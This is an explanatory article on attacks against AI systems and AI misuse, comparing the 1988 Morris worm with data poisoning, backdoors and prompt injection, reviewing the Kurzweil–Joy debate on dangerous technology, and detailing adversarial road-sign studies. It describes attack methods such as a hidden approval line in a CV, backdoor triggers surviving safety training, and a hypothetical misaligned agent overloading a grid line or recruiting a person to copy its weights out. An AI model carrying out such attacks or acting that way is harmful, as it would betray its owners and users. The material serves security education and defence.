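# Deliberate Attacks on AI Systems and the Misuse of Advanced AI: Kurzweil's Warning, Real Cases and Proposed Safeguards

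## How attacking an AI system differs from a computer worm or virus

Deliberate harm through artificial intelligence (AI) takes two main forms. In malicious interference, someone tries to make an AI system act against the interests of its owner, its users or the public. In misuse, someone uses a normally working system to cause harm. Misuse is possible because AI is a dual-use technology, meaning that the same ability can be used for good or harm. For example, a model that helps people find and repair security flaws can also help attackers find them.

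Security specialists have decades of experience with computer worms and viruses, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used the computer virus as a test case for whether society can contain dangerous technology. How much of that experience applies to AI depends on how AI systems work.

The core of such a system is a model, a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Instead of choosing these numbers by hand, engineers run a training process that adjusts them repeatedly until the model does well on a large set of examples. An image classifier learns from labelled pictures. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, learns from text, much of it from the public web, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Further training on a smaller, better set of material then teaches it to answer usefully and to refuse some requests. Anyone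 with a copy of the weights can run the model.

People steer a trained language model with plain text. The company that builds an application writes standing instructions, called the system prompt. The user adds a request, and the software often adds documents, web pages or emails for the model to work on. Many developers also connect the model to tools such as email, a browser or a command line, and feed the results of each action back to it as more text. A model that can act through tools is called an AI agent. Its permissions are the data it may read and the actions it may take.

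### The Morris worm

A worm is a program that runs on its own and copies itself from machine to machine across a network. A virus attaches itself to other programs or files and becomes active when its host program runs. Somebody released the standard example of a worm sometime after 5 p.m. US Eastern time on 2 November 1988, when the Internet connected a little over 60,000 computers. By the next morning, universities and laboratories across the United States were fighting it. On 5 November, the *New York Times* named its author as Robert T. Morris, a student at Cornell University.

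*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reconstructs how the worm spread. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, helped to stop it. The worm exploited programming errors in two common services. The first, fingerd, answered queries about a machine's users but did not check the length of those queries. An overlong query spilled into neighbouring memory, and the computer ran the excess as commands. The second, sendmail, delivered mail. It had a testing option, left on at many sites, that accepted commands in place of the recipient's address. The worm also guessed passwords by trying users' names, then a built-in list of 432 words, then the machine's own dictionary. Some sites reported that it quickly found more than half of their passwords. Finally, it used trusted logins, which let users move between machines without typing a password.

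The Morris worm had no code to destroy files. It stalled machines by filling them with copies of itself. A copy would normally look for another copy on the same machine, and if it found one, one of the two would eventually quit, but one copy in seven skipped the check.

Programmers at Berkeley published the first countermeasures, including a repair for sendmail, within twelve hours. By the evening of 4 November they had posted final repairs for both services, and by 8 November most machines were back on the network. Spafford estimated that the worm affected less than 5% of machines, for less than a few days. But the response was improvised, and warnings had to travel over the network that the worm was clogging. One of the earliest took well over a day to get through. After another break-in later that month, the US defence research agency DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT)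 to coordinate such work. In *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Spafford described the worm as the first major network-wide attack on computer systems.

### Why a patch worked in 1988

The errors in fingerd and sendmail were in specific lines of code. Programmers could rewrite those lines, and a machine running the corrected code was safe from that particular attack. Many attacks on AI exploit the way a model normally learns or reads, so the defender has no such lines to rewrite.

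Data poisoning exploits the way a model learns. An attacker plants material in the training data to change how the model behaves. The training process treats the planted examples like all the others, so nothing malfunctions. Poisoning can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a chosen trigger appears. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) give the example of an image model that produces the attacker's chosen answer whenever a picture contains a small white square.

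The other attacks work through what a model reads. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model misread it, often in ways a person would not notice. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in content the model reads, such as a web page or email, so the attacker never interacts with the system directly.

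David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why prompt injection is hard to prevent. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers learned to send the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never treats the contents as a command. Buffer overflows, such as the fingerd flaw, also come from confusing data with instructions, and engineers have built barriers against those too. A language model has no obvious place for such a barrier, because it receives the system prompt, the user's request and a stranger's email as one run of text and only predicts the next token.

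David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. He advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what a successful one can do. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to the same mixing of data and instructions, but they liken it to SQL injection. David C considers that comparison dangerous because it may lead web developers to expect a complete fix.

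Patches alone could not fully protect against attacks like the 1988 worm either. The worm took advantage of trusted logins, which were working as designed, and Spafford concluded that defeating that kind of attack meant replacing the mechanism altogether. He also predicted that programmers would keep using the unsafe routines behind the fingerd flaw and so create new flaws of the same sort. A patch also protects only the machines on which someone installs it, and many sites in 1988 lacked both the staff and the source code to keep up.

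Developers defend AI systems by training models to give priority to legitimate instructions and by filtering suspicious text. But Vassilev and colleagues point out that the widely used learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in parts of cryptography. Most defences are trusted because they have worked so far, which favours attackers who study a defence and change their attack in response. In 2026, Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* reported that prompt injection succeeds about half the time when the attacker gets ten attempts. A defence that stops the first attempt can therefore fail by the tenth, though the odds for any particular product may be quite different.

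### Accident, wrong goal, interference and misuse

Four kinds of AI failure are easy to confuse, and not all of them involve an attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of an AI agent that runs a power grid. If the agent has no information that a line needs maintenance and overloads it, the resulting power cut is an accident. If the agent has that information and overloads the line anyway, against its developer's intent, it is pursuing the wrong goal, which researchers call misalignment.

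If an outsider had slipped a false maintenance record into the files the agent reads, the blackout would look the same from the street, but the cause would be interference. If a hacker asked a capable chatbot for help attacking the grid, the chatbot would be working normally and the hacker would be misusing it.

Published schemes draw these distinctions differently. Shah and colleagues sort risks mainly by who has the bad intent, and define misuse as the user instructing the system to do harm. Indirect prompt injection fits this definition poorly because the user is usually the victim. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, separates malicious use, malfunctions and broader systemic risks; a hijacked assistant has elements of both malicious use and malfunction. Rescorla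 (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, comes closer to the division used here, distinguishing misbehaviour without any attacker, inputs that attackers construct to get a result they want, and direct use of AI by attackers.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Checking who may open an account does not stop a malicious document in an honest user's inbox, and narrowing an agent's permissions does little against a criminal who runs a private copy of a model. Shah and colleagues also mention a mixed case, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help copy the system's weights out of the company.

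Intent is also one of the two axes of an early classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy (2015), in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI*, asked how a system comes to be dangerous and at what stage, before or after deployment (its release into use). He allowed four causes:

- **On purpose.** Before deployment, an insider sabotages the software, a hacker alters it, or someone deliberately supplies unsafe training data. A developer may also build a harmful system from the start. After deployment, someone hacks the system, feeds it false information or orders it to do something illegal or dangerous.
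- **By mistake.** Designers choose the wrong goals or leave bugs in the code, and some of these come to light only in use, for instance when the system misinterprets a command.
- **Environment.** The cause lies in the system's surroundings. Yampolskiy's example after deployment is a cosmic ray that flips a single bit in the hardware.
- **Independently.** The system changes itself, through repeated self-improvement, into something dangerous.

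Yampolskiy considered deliberate harm the most important of the four problems and the hardest to defend against, because someone who builds a malicious system can include every other kind of fault in it. The argument is sound about what is possible, but it doesn't show how often such harm occurs. His "on purpose, after deployment" category also combines interference, such as hacking a system, with misuse, such as giving it a criminal order.

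The scheme is still in use, however. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to sort risks that other authors had listed. The March 2026 edition draws on 74 documents. Of the 1,480 risks that could be classified by cause, 35% were intentional and 35% unintentional, while the intent behind the rest was not clearly stated. About 62% arose after deployment and only 13% before it. These figures count the risks that authors have written about, so they do not measure how often harm occurs. Slattery and colleagues warn that the emphasis on released systems may hide dangers in development. Data poisoning, for example, begins at that stage.

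### The routes of attack

In practice, defenders need to know what an attacker needs access to. Vassilev and colleagues organise much of their guide around this question, and the table simplifies their scheme. The table's examples come from their guide, David C, and Shah and colleagues.

| Route | Plain example | What the attacker must control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs (adversarial examples) | A person wears glasses that cause a face-recognition system to misidentify the wearer | What the system sees at the moment of use |
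| Training data (data poisoning) | Someone buys a web address on a training set's list and replaces the page | Part of the material from which the model learns |
| Instructions (prompt injection) | A job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it | Text that the model will read |
| Theft of the model | An intruder copies the weights from a company's servers | The place where the company keeps the weights, or the account of someone with access |
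| Misuse | A hacker asks a model for help with an attack on critical infrastructure | Nothing beyond access to a working model |

Some attacks belong in more than one row of the table. To use a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker must usually control some of the training data and later put the trigger into an input. An attacker can also copy a model, at least in part, without getting its weights. Sending the model many queries and studying the answers is sometimes enough to build an imitation that performs about as well. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, attacks the developer's safeguards, usually in order to misuse the model.

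### Where the two kinds of attack overlap

An AI system is software on ordinary computers, so the methods of the 1988 worm still apply to it. Vassilev and colleagues note that AI systems inherit the weaknesses of the software supply chain, the outside code on which nearly every program depends, and add new dependencies, such as data and models from other organisations. Stealing a model's weights is mostly conventional hacking. An attacker can also slow the service for everyone else by sending queries that take enormous amounts of computing, much as the worm's many copies slowed the machines they infected.

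A tampered model published for others to build on resembles a virus more than a worm, because it reaches its victims inside something they chose to install. Researchers have found that backdoors can survive both further training by a new owner and additional safety training. Instructions that spread from one AI agent to another most closely resemble a worm.

The first poisoning attacks that Vassilev and colleagues record, from 2006, targeted systems that generated signatures for recognising computer worms.

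With agents, one break-in may combine both kinds of attack. An attacker may get in through a sentence in an email, then do the familiar damage of an intruder who can read files, send messages or run commands. David C tells developers to plan as though the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use. He cites the rule that while a model is processing text from an outside party, it should have no more privileges than that party would. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email would have only the access its owner would give the stranger.

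## Kurzweil's warning about advanced technology in the wrong hands

Ray Kurzweil invented the first reading machine for the blind and later became one of the best-known forecasters of artificial intelligence. Most of his forecasts are hopeful, but he has worried about deliberate harm for nearly as long as he has been making them. In his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he wrote that robot aircraft would need secure communications to stop an enemy from taking them over, and that the outcome would depend on who controlled the technology. Seizing the aircraft is malicious interference, which differs from misuse, where an owner sends working aircraft to do harm.

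In *A recipe for destruction*, a newspaper article about influenza, Kurzweil and Joy (2005) criticized the US government for putting the full genome of the 1918 flu virus on the web. They wanted international agreements to keep "recipes for weapons of mass destruction from falling into the wrong hands". Bill Joy, who had helped to found the computer company Sun Microsystems, had been arguing with Kurzweil for years about how to contain such dangers.

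### The dispute with Bill Joy

Kurzweil and Bill Joy met at a conference in the autumn of 1998. Kurzweil gave Joy part of his next book to read, and Joy felt sure that it understated the dangers. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) grouped together genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building with individual atoms and molecules) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines. All three could produce things that copy themselves. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but Joy expected that knowledge alone would be enough for the new technologies. Small groups or "extreme individuals" could then do damage on a scale that used to take a state. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous lines of research.

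Later that year, in *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted most of Joy's diagnosis but rejected his remedy. He wrote that in public debates he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such technologies were impossible.

He kept returning to the subject. In 2002 he discussed it with Gilder and Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, at a panel that *Partisan Review* printed as *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002). Kurzweil (2006) went into more detail in a lecture for a journal of the Terasem Movement, a group that promotes life extension. He wrote an essay on AI for *Time* in 2014, and Kurzweil (2024), in *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an extract from his book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, brought the argument up to date. Taken together, these texts give an argument in five steps:

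1. An ability serves whatever purpose its user has.
2. On a massive scale, deliberate harm is likelier than accident.
3. Banning a broad field of research drives it underground, where the least responsible people carry it on.
4. Defences grow along with threats, as they did against computer viruses.
5. A defence must be more intelligent than the threat.

Kurzweil himself says that the last step fails against a hostile intelligence greater than ours.

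### Does the same ability help both sides equally?

In 2024, Kurzweil gave the example of a drone that delivers medicine to a hospital when rain has closed the roads. The same drone could later carry an explosive there. He also imagines people authorising a future AI to stop an incoming nuclear attack. Any system general enough to do that, he writes, could also be used to attack. He concludes that it is very difficult to restrict a fundamental AI capability in a useful way, because the same ability can be used for good or harm.

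Joy agreed that the new technologies do not divide neatly into civilian and military kinds, but he thought that, as with nuclear technology, destructive uses of nanotechnology were far easier to create than constructive ones. If he is right, giving everyone the same ability favours the attacker.

Kurzweil replied that people two centuries ago would have thought it mad to live with today's nuclear arsenals, yet few people in 2000 would have gone back to the short, disease-filled lives of that time. This is a good answer to someone who thinks technology has done more harm than good overall, but it does not address Joy's worry that a single disaster could end a long run of benefits. Joy quoted Kurzweil's own estimate that humanity had only "a better than even chance of making it through".

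### Accident or intent

Kurzweil (2006) thought the main danger was deliberate destruction rather than accidents. He pointed out that nobody builds an atomic bomb by mistake, and that anything deadly on a massive scale takes very careful engineering towards a destructive goal. Small accidents certainly happen, but he expected someone to engineer the large dangers on purpose, because recent history showed that people do such things.

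Joy feared that a simple laboratory mistake could release "gray goo", a mass of tiny self-copying machines that would consume the living world. Kurzweil thought gray goo was possible but expected any actual release to be deliberate.

The engineering argument works well for bombs and less well for AI. Developers put enormous effort into making models good at programming, for ordinary commercial reasons, and the ability to find and exploit security flaws comes with it. This leaves an attacker with much less to engineer, and sometimes a request is enough. The argument therefore understates how easy misuse could become. It is also less reassuring about accidents than Kurzweil supposed, since a highly capable system with the wrong goal could do great damage even if nobody designed it as a weapon. His own worst case, an "unfriendly" AI that does not share human values, does not require a human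 attacker.

### Would a ban only drive the work underground?

Kurzweil distinguished three levels of relinquishment. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people, wanted to give up modern technology altogether. Joy wanted to give up certain fields or lines of research. Kurzweil favoured "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up only specific dangerous designs.

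Kurzweil had several reasons for rejecting the idea of giving up whole fields of technology. Nanotechnology, for example, results from a general trend towards smaller parts, and many separate projects with different goals pursue it, so there is no central programme to close. He also argued that the benefits and dangers of technology are hard to separate. He quoted Kaczynski, with some discomfort, because he thought Kaczynski was right that medicine cannot advance without chemistry, physics and computer science. Giving up a whole field would mean telling cancer patients that researchers had cancelled their treatments because someone might misuse the science. The work would also continue without ethical or regulatory oversight, and only terrorists and other irresponsible people would have the deadly expertise.

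One of Kurzweil's fine-grained examples came from the Foresight Institute, founded by the nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler. The institute proposed a guideline that researchers should not build physical things that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another example was the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle. Under this design, a self-copying device would have to fetch its copying instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them.

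Joy cited a precedent for going further. The United States gave up biological weapons unilaterally after realising that they take great effort to create but are then easy to copy. The conventions of 1972 and 1993 extended the principle to other countries and to chemical weapons. Joy admitted that verifying compliance would be harder for technologies with large commercial markets. Inspectors would need unprecedented access, which would conflict with protecting privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would need the courage to report violations.

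The precedent of biological weapons supports both men. Most countries renounced them, and the norm has lasted. But the Soviet Union, a party to the 1972 convention, secretly ran a very large weapons programme for years afterwards, much as Kurzweil's argument would predict.

The two of them agreed about the 1918 flu virus. They reasoned that an atomic bomb design is of limited use without plutonium or enriched uranium, whereas someone with the virus's genome would need no such rare material. Releasing a deadly, contagious virus could also kill far more people than a bomb in a city. They proposed that scientists publish particular findings, such as the role of a key mutation, but share the full sequence only with researchers who could give suitable security assurances. Kurzweil's case for open knowledge therefore has an exception for information that is close to being a weapon in itself.

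In *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*, Kurzweil (2023) explained why he had not signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. He found that criterion too vague to be practical. He also saw a coordination problem, because those who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or countries that did not. In 2024 he made a similar argument about lethal autonomous weapons, asking whether people would really want their own side to observe a ban if hostile forces ignored it.

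These arguments are about competition, and they hold even if nobody works in secret. The underground argument is weaker for training. Joy's small group needs no large facility, but training a leading model takes data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide and come from few suppliers. The argument is stronger for finished models, because a later ban would not bring back copies of the weights already in private hands.

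### The computer virus as a test case

Kurzweil's main evidence that defence can keep up is the history of computer viruses. When viruses first appeared, he recalled, people warned that increasingly sophisticated ones could destroy the networks they infected. Viruses did become more sophisticated, but the networks survived. He credited a "technological immune system", his name for the loose collection of people and programs that detect new malicious software and distribute a countermeasure. In his 2006 account, the response arrives within hours or days. He admitted that the system was chaotic and imperfect and failed to prevent a lot of damage.

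In 2000 he put the damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefits of computers and networks, so the benefits were more than a thousand times as large. By 2006 he put the damage in the billions of dollars and the benefits at "hundreds of times" that. He gave no calculation for either figure, and the second is less favourable than the first, so they are best read as rough impressions. His claim that networks survived doesn't depend on these figures.

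Joy had already objected that the comparison was too simple. After about 25 years of working on computer networks, he thought runaway copying there could at worst disable a machine or take down a network, whereas in biology or nanotechnology it could do serious damage in the physical world.

Kurzweil accepted the difference and argued that it helped his case. Because viruses usually destroy only files, more people are willing to write them and society is fairly relaxed about stopping them. He told the 2002 panel that the effort against self-replicating threats that could kill on a large scale would be hundreds of times more intense, and that "we're likely to do even better".

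One weakness of this reply is that a death toll would put off only casual virus writers, whereas the second step of Kurzweil's argument is about determined people who want the destruction. Another is that it assumes more effort makes up for less time. Kurzweil (2006) described a nanotechnology attack in which it would not. Self-copying "nanobots", or molecule-sized robots, first spread unnoticed throughout the living world, using only one in a thousand trillion of its carbon atoms. At a trigger, they all start copying themselves where they are and destroy the biosphere in about ninety minutes. Growth by a factor of a thousand trillion takes about fifty doublings, so each would last less than two minutes. With ten minutes left, the nanobots would have consumed only about 2% of the carbon. Kurzweil concluded that nobody could start designing a defence at that point, but the immune system in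 his test case worked by responding after a new virus had appeared.

Lanier objected that uniform systems invite attack, because a flaw in one machine is a flaw in all of them. The 1988 worm, for example, ran on only two makes of computer, one of them made by Sun. Both used versions of Berkeley Unix, an operating system that Joy had helped write.

Uniformity also helps defenders, because a single fix works everywhere, as the fixes to fingerd and sendmail did in 1988. Many AI products run on a small number of models, so a trick that works on one model may work on all the products built on it. Defenders of these products benefit less from uniformity, because weaknesses such as prompt injection have no complete fix.

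Kurzweil also said in 2006 that the immune system succeeded because nobody certified programmers or their products, so defenders could release new tools without waiting for approval, and because they had the same tools as the virus writers. Speed probably did matter, but the unregulated industry also had help from the government, which created CERT, the response team that followed the 1988 worm. Equal access to tools is an advantage only if defenders can act on a discovery as quickly as attackers, which was the issue when programmers hurried to repair the programming language PHP in October 2026.

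### A defence more intelligent than the threat

In his 2006 lecture, Kurzweil discussed what a nanotechnology immune system would need, a question he had debated with the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. Freitas proposed a system that would detect hostile nanobots, quickly design an antidote and have factories turn out large numbers of defenders that could not copy themselves. Kurzweil thought this would work in the early stages, but that a fixed defence would fail as the attacking nanobots became more intelligent. He thought the defenders would eventually have to copy themselves too, as the cells of the human immune system do.

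That creates a new problem, since a self-copying defence spread throughout the environment looks just like the first stage of the attack. "But how can you tell?" Kurzweil asked. Joy had warned that such a shield could turn on the world it was meant to protect. Kurzweil replied that the human immune system sometimes attacks the body too, but people would not last long without one. That is a fair reason to think a dangerous defence can be worth having, but it gives no way to tell beforehand whether a particular one is.

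Kurzweil also saw limits to fixed barriers. He thought the broadcast architecture would make nanotechnology safer than biology, but that a determined person could find ways to defeat it. He therefore argued that the solution "has to be more intelligent than the challenge".

Ordinary computer security suggests that Kurzweil's rule is too strong. A corrected length check in fingerd stops the overlong query, and an email assistant with no permission to send money cannot send any, even if an attacker manipulates it. These measures work however intelligent the attacker is, but they cover only the route they were built for, and an intelligent attacker looks for another. The 1988 worm carried four methods of getting into machines, so that if one was blocked another might work. The rule is more plausible for the contest as a whole, in which defenders have to keep finding open routes before the attacker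 does.

In the lecture he then ranked the dangers. He said nanotechnology can protect people from hostile biology, and intelligent technology can protect them from hostile nanotechnology. He found no similar protection against a system more intelligent than its human opponents and bent on their destruction, saying "there is really not much you can do about it". He regarded intelligence as the most powerful force in the universe, and thought the civilisations that used it best in their technology had generally prevailed, "for good or bad".

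Advanced technologies have not developed in the order Kurzweil expected. In 2006 he predicted true nanotechnology in the late 2010s and the 2020s, with strong AI, meaning AI at or beyond human level, as the last challenge. Nobody has built a self-copying nanobot, while AI has advanced very quickly. Society is therefore approaching strong AI, the danger for which he had no technical answer, without the practice he expected nanotechnology to provide.

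The bleak conclusion applies to an AI that is itself hostile and smarter than everyone opposing it. Against a criminal with a capable model, the defenders can have models too, perhaps better ones, so the fifth step's advice to keep the defence ahead is still usable.

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, also thought Kurzweil had given up too soon on hostile AI. Kurzweil had claimed that "there is no purely technical strategy" because a greater intelligence will always get around the measures of a lesser one. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) replied that designers could build the greater intelligence so that it does not want to get around them. He accepted that some people would ignore the rules and build machines with other values. He proposed developing law-abiding AIs that could find and eliminate those machines, and noted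 that this was very close to Kurzweil's own plan for biology and nanotechnology.

Hibbard's proposal replaces the problem of restraining a hostile mind with that of producing a friendly one, which seems a better problem to have. It depends on giving an advanced system the values one intends, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. The law-abiding AIs would also have to be at least as capable as the lawless ones, so it still matters a great deal who builds the most capable system first. Hibbard considered the task very difficult but necessary.

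### Values, institutions and rules

Kurzweil saw no technical answer to a hostile superior intelligence, so he looked to society for protection. He told an audience in 2006 that AI is coming from within human civilisation, not invading from outside, and will merge with human bodies and brains. He therefore argued that the best protection is for that civilisation to live by openness, democracy and the free exchange of information. He admitted that this was not foolproof and called it "really the best we can do".

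The 2024 version adds the economic argument that people will build AI to solve real human problems and each step will have to win acceptance in the market, which creates strong incentives to make AI beneficial. Kurzweil also argues that AI will reflect human values because "in an important sense" it will be us.

Hibbard had asked in 2005, "But which of us?" His answer was the wealthy and powerful at first, and everyone else later if they allowed it. He feared that without regulation, AI would extend existing military and economic competition until the gaps in intelligence between people were wider than those between people and their pets. He pointed out that nuclear weapons are also built and controlled by "us", and that nobody would leave them to an open market. He also used the flu article against Kurzweil, arguing that if Kurzweil wanted secrecy for a virus, AI needed at least the same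 safeguards because it was more dangerous. In *The Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, Hibbard (2006) suggested that treaties like those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons could cover intelligent weapons.

The analogy with nuclear weapons is imperfect, since AI also has civilian uses in places such as hospitals and schools. But the question "which of us?" is a serious one for Kurzweil, because the danger he and Joy described comes from a few people whose values most others reject. An AI that faithfully reflected its user's values would offer no protection if that user were a terrorist.

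By 2024 Kurzweil had moved some way towards Hibbard. He saw the European Union's AI Act and a declaration on AI safety by 28 countries as encouraging signs. He expected early regulation to contain mistakes and thought the key question was how quickly policymakers could learn from them. He still relied mainly on institutions and ethical progress, citing the psychologist Steven Pinker's figures for the long decline of violence, including a fall of several hundredfold in the rate of death in war over six centuries. Those figures are good evidence that institutions can restrain most people, but weaker evidence that they can restrain the rare attacker, whose reach the technology extends.

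His more specific proposals are fairly modest. In 2014 he pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference as an example. Biologists there agreed on guidelines for work that combines DNA from different organisms, and he wrote that these had worked very well, with no significant problems, accidental or intentional, in 39 years. In 2017 he attended a conference modelled on it, which produced a set of principles for AI, including that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm. Such guidelines are best suited to preventing accidents, because they bind only people who want to follow them. A deliberate attacker can ignore them, and Kurzweil thought deliberate harm was the greater danger.

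The 2014 essay also reports an idea for controlling unauthorised use, in which developers would clearly define the mission of each AI program and build in "encrypted safeguards". Kurzweil's essay does not explain how these would work, but the robot aircraft of 1990 suggest one reading. Encryption can verify that an order comes from the rightful controller, which keeps an enemy from sending orders, but it does not prevent the rightful controller from doing harm. It also does not stop indirect prompt injection, because the system is allowed to open the email or page that contains the hostile instructions. A defined mission would be more useful against that attack, at least for narrow products. For example, the developer of an assistant that only summarises documents can deny it permission to send messages. This is harder with the general-purpose models that now underlie most products, because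 they are built to do almost anything and so have little defined mission to enforce.

### AI in a billion hands

Kurzweil also hopes that AI will be widely distributed. His 2014 essay contrasted films in which one or two groups fight for control of "the AI" with reality, where one or two billion people already had AI. He ended the 2024 extract by calling for a world in which the powers of AI are "broadly distributed", so that their effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole. This partly answers Hibbard's question, since the values of the wealthy and powerful would not be the only ones that count. It also guards against a single government or company turning the technology on everyone else.

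The same distribution puts the technology within reach of attackers. Afifi-Sabet recalls in *Quote of the day by computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on AI* that Hinton, whose work on neural networks won a Nobel Prize, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and that he found it hard to see how anyone could stop bad actors from using it for bad things. Joy had expressed the same worry about extreme individuals 23 years earlier. Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that AI would amplify people's intelligence whatever their values, and that it creates new threats but will also greatly improve the means of dealing with them.

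Whether that is enough depends on the kind of harm. Fraud and break-ins are frequent but limited, so a billion people with good tools can absorb some losses, learn from them and recover, as they did with computer viruses. When one person can cause irreversible harm in a single act, the number of well-meaning users matters much less than the number of malicious ones. Kurzweil's judgement in the flu case fits this distinction. He was content for computer virus writers to have the same programming tools as everyone else, but he wanted only vetted scientists to have the genome.

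Kurzweil has not drawn such a line for AI, where it would be harder to draw. A genome is a single document that its publishers can withhold while releasing the useful findings. A capable model contains helpful and dangerous knowledge in the same weights, so its developer must either release the weights, which is irreversible, or keep them on its own servers, where it can refuse requests and close accounts. Some AI companies already limit their strongest models to selected users, which is closer to the policy Kurzweil and Joy wanted for the virus than to the broad distribution Kurzweil wants for AI.

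## Altered road signs that deceive vehicles and drones

The secure communications that Kurzweil wanted for robot aircraft would not protect their cameras. Anyone who can put an object in view of a car or drone has a way to influence it without breaking into its software. Researchers have tried this for about a decade, mostly with road signs, and their success rates range from 0% to 100%, depending largely on what they tested.

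### Why many tiny changes add up

Early explanations of why adversarial examples fool models pointed to the complexity of neural networks. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that even a very simple model can be fooled if it has enough input values.

Take a linear model that decides whether a picture shows a stop sign. Each input x is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The model multiplies each input by a weight w and adds up the results:

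score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

A score above zero means "stop sign". An attacker who wants to lower the score darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one, so that all the changes push the same way. If the picture has 10,000 inputs, the weights have an average size of 0.01 and the attacker changes each input by 0.01, the score shifts by

0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0

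The picture's score falls from 0.6 to −0.4, which reverses the model's answer, although no pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of its range. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.01. This is why a model can cope well with ordinary camera noise and still fail against an attacker. Larger pictures are more vulnerable because doubling the number of inputs doubles the shift an attacker can cause.

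For models in general, the attacker's problem is to find the small change η that most increases the model's error J:

maximise J(θ, x + η, y), with no element of η larger than ε

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for the original input, y for the correct answer and ε for the largest change allowed to any one value in x. Goodfellow and colleagues approximated the solution in one step. They calculated whether raising each value would increase or reduce the error, then moved every value by ε in the direction that increased the error. In a test on handwritten digits, the changes were visible but a person could still read the digits. One network got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

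The linear arithmetic probably doesn't fully explain why the attack works on deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports measurements in which the original and altered images fell in different linear regions of the network, and the network behaved less linearly in the attacker's direction than in a random one. Images that fool one model often fool others trained for the same task, so an attacker can practise on a public model and hope the result carries over to a car whose software is secret.

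### Stickers on a stop sign

Tiny changes to a road sign rarely fool an image classifier outdoors, because a camera may not register them, printers get colours slightly wrong, and the camera's view of the sign changes as the car approaches. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore tried to make changes that people would see but ignore. They designed black and white stickers that resembled graffiti, and chose the pattern that worked best on average over many photographs and simulated views of the sign.

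The researchers tested the stickers on two sign classifiers they had built. In the laboratory, they photographed a real stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. In the drive-by tests, they filmed the sign with a phone fixed to a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving towards it at up to 20 mph, and classified every tenth frame. The first classifier identified the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the drive-by frames. The second, tested with a different set of stickers, identified it as a speed limit of 80 in 80% of the laboratory images and 87.5% of the frames. Both classified the sign correctly without stickers in the baseline tests.

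The study got these well-known results under conditions that favoured the attacker. The team had full access to the models and cropped each image around the sign by hand. With rougher automatic cropping, the rate of intended misreadings fell to 70% for one classifier and 60% for the other. A car must also first find the sign in the whole scene, using a different kind of model called a detector. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the altered signs failed against such models. Eykholt's team then improved the attack so that it fooled a detector, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition.

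### Tests on production cars

An attack that fools one car may not work on others. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, made by leading brands in the United States, and drove them past altered signs on the roof of a parking structure. They rebuilt the three most promising published methods for making a sign undetectable, including the improved sticker method, and used two public AI models to generate the patterns.

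This gave thirty combinations of car, sign and pattern, and the team tested each one three times. Two combinations worked every time, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, and the other twenty-eight never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for attacks on unfamiliar models.

Wang and colleagues found one likely reason in a feature they call spatial memorization. They showed a parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. A pattern meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work during the whole approach, because the car stores the sign after a single clear detection.

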